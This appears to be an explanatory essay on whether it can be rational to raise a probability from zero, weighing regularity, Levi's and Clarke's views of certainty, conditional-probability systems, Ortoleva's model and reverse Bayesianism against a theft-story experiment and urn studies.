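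Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiments, so the evidence on revised zeros still comes from 58 students who rated the suspects in one story twice. None of them had to say whether 0% meant "impossible". Research on quantum models has continued, and *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reviews it.

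## Can it be rational to revise a probability of zero?

Some of the students who typed 0 for Chad may have meant it literally. If they did, whether it was unreasonable to raise his probability to 34% depends on what a probability of zero commits a person to, which philosophers and economists disagree about.

### The case for never using zero

Regularity is the principle that a person should give probability zero only to what cannot be true. It makes Cromwell's rule a requirement of rationality, not just practical advice. Earman's *Believing the Unbelievable* lists several well-known philosophers of probability who have defended regularity, including David Lewis and Richard Jeffrey.

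The usual argument for regularity is about betting. A student who assigns a literal zero probability to Chad being the thief should be willing to give away a ticket that pays $100 if he is. She can't gain from this and might lose $100. Earman finds the argument weak because she loses only if Chad is guilty, and she sees no chance of that. People whose probabilities break the basic axioms, by contrast, can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens.

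If regularity is right, her mistake was answering zero in the first place. Raising the probability violates Bayes' rule, but it leaves her with more sensible beliefs than she had before.

### Outcomes that must have probability zero

The main objection to regularity comes from cases with infinitely many outcomes. If a dart with a perfectly sharp tip lands somewhere on a line, at most 100 points can have a probability of 1% or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, and so on. The points with a probability above zero can therefore be at most as numerous as the whole numbers. A line has more points than that, so nearly all of them must have probability zero, although the dart is certain to hit some point. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls such outcomes "genuine possibilities".

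Defenders of regularity can reply by allowing infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than 1/N for every whole number N. Mathematicians have shown how to give every point on the line the same infinitesimal probability. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that this doesn't help with a fair coin tossed forever. Heads on every toss is half as probable as heads on every toss after the first. But the later tosses are also an endless series, so the two probabilities should be equal, and zero is the only probability equal to half of itself.

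The philosopher Kenny Easwaran adds that two events can differ in important ways even if both have probability zero. For example, the dart could land on a given point on the line, but it couldn't land on two points at once.

These arguments show that a probability of zero doesn't always mean impossible, but they don't justify assigning zero to Chad, because the form had only ten entries and all ten could mathematically be positive.

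Earman has another objection, which does apply to ordinary cases. Anyone who learns something for certain must give probability zero to everything that conflicts with it. If a woman gives each card in a pack a 1 in 52 chance of being drawn and then sees the queen of hearts drawn, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of each of the other 51 cards to zero. So a person who starts out regular stops being regular after learning one thing for certain.

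Jeffrey argued that observation seldom justifies complete certainty. If someone is 99% sure of what she saw, her new credences are an average of what she would believe if she had seen correctly and if she hadn't, with weights of 99% and 1%. This keeps positive probabilities from falling to zero. Earman agrees that people sometimes learn this way, but he mocks the idea that they always must, comparing it to advice to look at things only by "dim, flickering candle light".

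### Giving up a certainty

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people are certain of many things and can be right to change their minds about them. In his account, a person's certainties determine which possibilities she takes seriously. She spreads her probability over those and gives everything else zero. To raise a zero, she first gives up the certainty that led to it. She then assigns probabilities as if she had never held that certainty, and applies Bayes' rule from there.

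Suppose a student gives Chad a probability of zero because she is certain that nobody in the family would steal from Jane. Without that belief, she would give him 10%. The story of the crashed car persuades her to drop the belief. If the story also has a likelihood ratio of 4.6, she updates from 10% rather than zero and ends at 34%.

Levi thought people need a reason to drop a certainty, such as an observation that contradicts what they believed or a rival explanation good enough to deserve a fair hearing. Chad's debt doesn't contradict the belief that the family is honest, so the student would have to rely on the second kind of reason.

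Roger Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) that to believe something is to have a credence of 1 in it, and that credences depend on context. He explains in *Assertion, belief, and context* (2018) that what someone believes depends on which alternatives she is considering, so she can lose certainty by considering more of them. A student who is thinking only about outsiders believes that Chad is innocent, so she gives a 0% probability that he is guilty. If she considered the whole household, she might give 2%. The car story makes her consider the whole household, and its likelihood ratio of 25 raises the probability from 2% to 34%.

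*Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects Clarke's account, on which a person's credence can change with context even when the evidence stays the same. This makes violations of Bayes' rule hard to detect, because an analyst can always attribute an awkward change in credence to a new context. The account also fits the theft experiments poorly. The form asked students how likely Chad was to be the thief, which should have been enough to make them consider him.

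### Conditional probabilities after a zero

The ordinary formula for P(A | B) has no answer when P(B) is zero. Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi avoided this by treating conditional probability as the basic concept. In the simplest version of their approach, P(A | B) exists for every B that isn't a contradiction, and if A implies B and B implies C, then

P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C)

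When P(B | C) is positive, this gives the ordinary formula. When it is zero, P(A | C) is zero too, and P(A | B) can be any number from 0 to 1.

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, prefers an older theory by Andrei Kolmogorov, which ties conditional probabilities more closely to ordinary ones. In one of Rescorla's examples, a man called John has a 2.5% chance of a rare disease and takes a test that is right 95% of the time whether or not he has it. He misreads the medical report as positive, becomes certain of that result, and raises his credence in the disease to 33%. He then looks again and sees that the result was negative, which he had given probability zero after the misreading.

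John can't use the ordinary formula. But before he opened the report, his credence in the disease given a negative result was 1 in 742, or 0.13%. Rescorla argues that learning the result gave John no reason to change what he thought each result would mean, so his credence in the disease should now be 0.13%. His credence in a negative result goes from 93% to 0% to 100%, and each change is reasonable. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* defends this kind of updating by proving that, in many learning situations, it is the only method that protects a person from a set of bets that is sure to lose.

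Economists often describe the same idea with lexicographic beliefs, which are a ranked list of probability distributions. A person uses the first distribution until something happens that it gave a probability of zero, and then moves down the list. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies a version in which the person searches the list until she finds a distribution that gives the surprise a positive probability, then updates it by Bayes' rule.

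For example, a detective's first distribution might give the burglar 60% and the cleaner 40%. His second, which covers only the family, gives Jane 50%, Chad 30% and Cheryl 20%. If an alarm log proves that no outsider could have taken the jewellery, the detective switches to the second distribution, and Chad goes from 0% to 30%.

The detective can give Chad's guilt a probability of zero in the first distribution and still think it possible. He would accept a free ticket that pays if Chad is guilty, but he wouldn't pay even a cent for it. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) uses the term "implausible events" for events that a person gives zero prior probability but still considers possible. Such events can affect the person's choices even before they happen.

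Earman objects that these theories allow a revision without specifying what it should be. The detective's first distribution doesn't determine whether the second should give Chad 30% or 90%. Rescorla's approach gives John an answer because he had a view about negative results before he opened the report. It gives less guidance to someone who has never thought about what she would believe if the family were involved.

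Using conditional probabilities to defend the students has a more serious problem. If a student gives the car story any positive probability, even one in a billion, the ordinary formula still applies and Chad's probability stays at zero. These theories therefore allow it to rise only if she also gave the story probability zero. The detective's case meets this condition because his first distribution ruled out the alarm log. A debt to a mechanic is surprising for a boy of 11, but it's hard to see why a student would rule it out completely.

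### Choosing a new prior

The economist Pietro Ortoleva's model allows large revisions after evidence that was unlikely but did not have a probability of zero. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) gives the example of an investor who relies on an economic model until a financial crisis occurs that the model made very improbable. Instead of just updating her probabilities, she may decide that she had the wrong model.

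In Ortoleva's theory, a person has several candidate priors and a weight for each. She first uses the one with the most weight and ignores the others. If new information had a probability above some threshold under that prior, she updates it by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights on all the priors, picks the one that now has the most weight, and updates it.

Suppose a student has two pictures of Jane's household and a threshold of 1%. In the second picture, the car story has a probability of 8% if Chad is the thief and 4% if he isn't, giving an overall probability of 4.8%.

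| | An ordinary family | A family with secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at first | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that Chad is the thief | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of the car story | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Weight after the story | 29% | 71% |
| Chance that Chad is the thief after the story | 0% | 33% |

She starts with the first picture and answers 0%. The story's probability falls below her threshold, so she reconsiders, switches to the second picture and answers 33%. A Bayesian with the same weights would have used both pictures throughout, moving from 4% to 24%. Ortoleva's model resembles the modal response hypothesis, in which a person also reports the most plausible value instead of an average. In both, a person can answer zero even when their credence is substantial.

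The switch is less clearly rational. Ortoleva wanted to describe how people overreact to unexpected news, and someone who revises beliefs this way can make plans that she later refuses to carry out. Weinstein (2012) partly defends the switch in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, arguing that someone who rarely changes models is vulnerable only to small guaranteed losses, which may be worth accepting to escape a bad model.

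### Possibilities that nobody had considered

All of these theories concern a possibility that the person could have considered. If she has never thought of it, she has no probability for it, not even zero. Surveys blur this distinction because asking about an event makes people aware of it, though they can still be unaware of the ways it could happen. The students knew that Chad was a suspect, but probably none of them had thought of a boy stealing to pay for a crashed car.

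The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility appears. The person reduces the old probabilities in proportion, so that the odds between them stay the same. If three suspects have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the person then learns of a lodger and assigns the lodger 34%, the three drop to about 33%, 20% and 13%. The rule doesn't determine what probability the lodger should get.

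In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2022), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested the rule in two experiments. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price they would accept for a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed that it contained a new prize, and tipped its 15 balls into the first. The new prize was 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. Everyone then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes again.

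About half of the participants had heard at the start that the urn contained "two and only two prizes". The rest knew that the experimenters might add new prizes at any point.

The ratio between the two original estimates hardly changed on average. The average change was between −0.04 and 0.02 in the four groups, and was statistically significant in only one. People did take the new balls into account, since their estimates for the two old prizes fell by a total of 18 to 24 percentage points, and the new balls made up 20% of the combined urn. Individual ratios were less stable than the average. Only 68 of 343 people kept exactly the same ratio, and the others moved it in both directions, mostly by small amounts.

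In their first estimates, only six of the 193 people who knew that new prizes might appear left any probability for a prize they hadn't seen. For almost all the others, the two estimates added up to exactly 100%. Yet the 193 asked 22% to 25% more for a draw than the people who had heard there were only two prizes. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope for something better, although they note that people often ask more for uncertain prospects. If they are right, people divided 100% between the two prizes they had seen because nobody had asked about others, not because they believed that nothing new could appear.

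In the second experiment, Becker and colleagues did ask about unseen colours. They had 174 people at the University of Warwick draw 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours were inside. After every draw, participants estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of colours they hadn't. Most people now gave unseen colours a positive number at first, and about a third still did after the last draw.

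The ratios between familiar colours again stayed about the same when a new one appeared, and none of nine tests for a change was significant after correction for multiple testing. This is partly because 20% to 42% of people, depending on the comparison, did not change their estimates for those colours, which was easy because a button filled in their previous answers.

The same people made a different mistake when they drew a new colour. If someone expects 20 marbles of unseen colours and then draws a green one, they should count most of the green marbles as part of those 20. Instead, people's estimates for the new colour and the colours still unseen added up to 1.2 to 2.3 times their earlier estimate for unseen colours. So people can keep old possibilities in proportion without being good Bayesians in general.

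The right answer was fairly easy to see in these experiments, since anyone could tell that the old balls were still in the urn. It's harder to know what should stay the same when a respectable doctor turns out to be a gambler. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that when the whole situation might have changed, people eventually abandoned their old view for a completely different one. This result is closer to Ortoleva's model than to reverse Bayesianism.

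### What each theory implies about a move from 0% to 34%

For each theory, the table gives the condition under which a student's revision would be reasonable or expected, and something else that should then be true of the student.

| Theory | Condition for the move | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity and Bayes' rule | Her 0% stood for a small positive number | She would pay something for a ticket on Chad |
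| Levi | She had good reason to drop a certainty that ruled Chad out | She can say what she no longer takes for granted |
| Clarke | She had been ignoring Chad | Asking her to take him seriously raises the zero without new evidence |
| Conditional probability or lexicographic beliefs | She gave the car story probability zero too | Evidence she thought merely unlikely leaves Chad at zero |
| Ortoleva | The story's probability was at or below her threshold | Less surprising evidence leaves Chad at zero |
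| Reverse Bayesianism | The story revealed a possibility she had never considered | The odds between the old possibilities stay the same |

The 34% figure doesn't favour any of the theories because each, like the quantum model, can fit almost any answer once something has reopened the question of Chad's guilt.

The ratings of the other suspects are only slightly more informative. On average, they fell by roughly the same proportion, as reverse Bayesianism predicts, but Bayes' rule also predicts this if the students' zeros stood for small positive numbers. The 38% of students who lowered another suspect's rating from a positive number to zero broke both rules, if they meant those zeros literally. In Ortoleva's model, they could have switched to a prior that ruled the suspect out, but careless use of zero explains their answers just as well.

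The small rises from zero in the older murder mysteries followed ordinary clues, which provides a little evidence about the role of surprise. Neither lexicographic beliefs nor Ortoleva's model would allow such rises if the zeros were literal, but the changes may only reflect rounding.

Data on people's choices cannot distinguish some of the theories, however much is collected. Dominiak and colleagues prove that their ranked list of beliefs leads to the same behaviour as one of the standard systems of conditional probability, and that it is a special case of Ortoleva's model. Only a person's reactions to evidence she thought unlikely but possible can show that Ortoleva's more general model is needed to describe her behaviour.

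The theft experiments can't provide this evidence, because nobody asked the students how likely the car story was before they read it. A new experiment could ask participants for the probability of several family secrets, then reveal one they had rated at 0%, 1% or 20%. The secrets would need to be equally strong evidence against Chad. If a participant's 0% for Chad meant a small positive probability, Chad's probability should rise by the same amount in all three cases. If the participant had lexicographic beliefs, it should rise only after the secret rated at 0%. In Ortoleva's model, it might also rise after the secret rated at 1%. The researchers would have to ask what participants meant by 0% for both the secret and Chad, since both answers are ambiguous.
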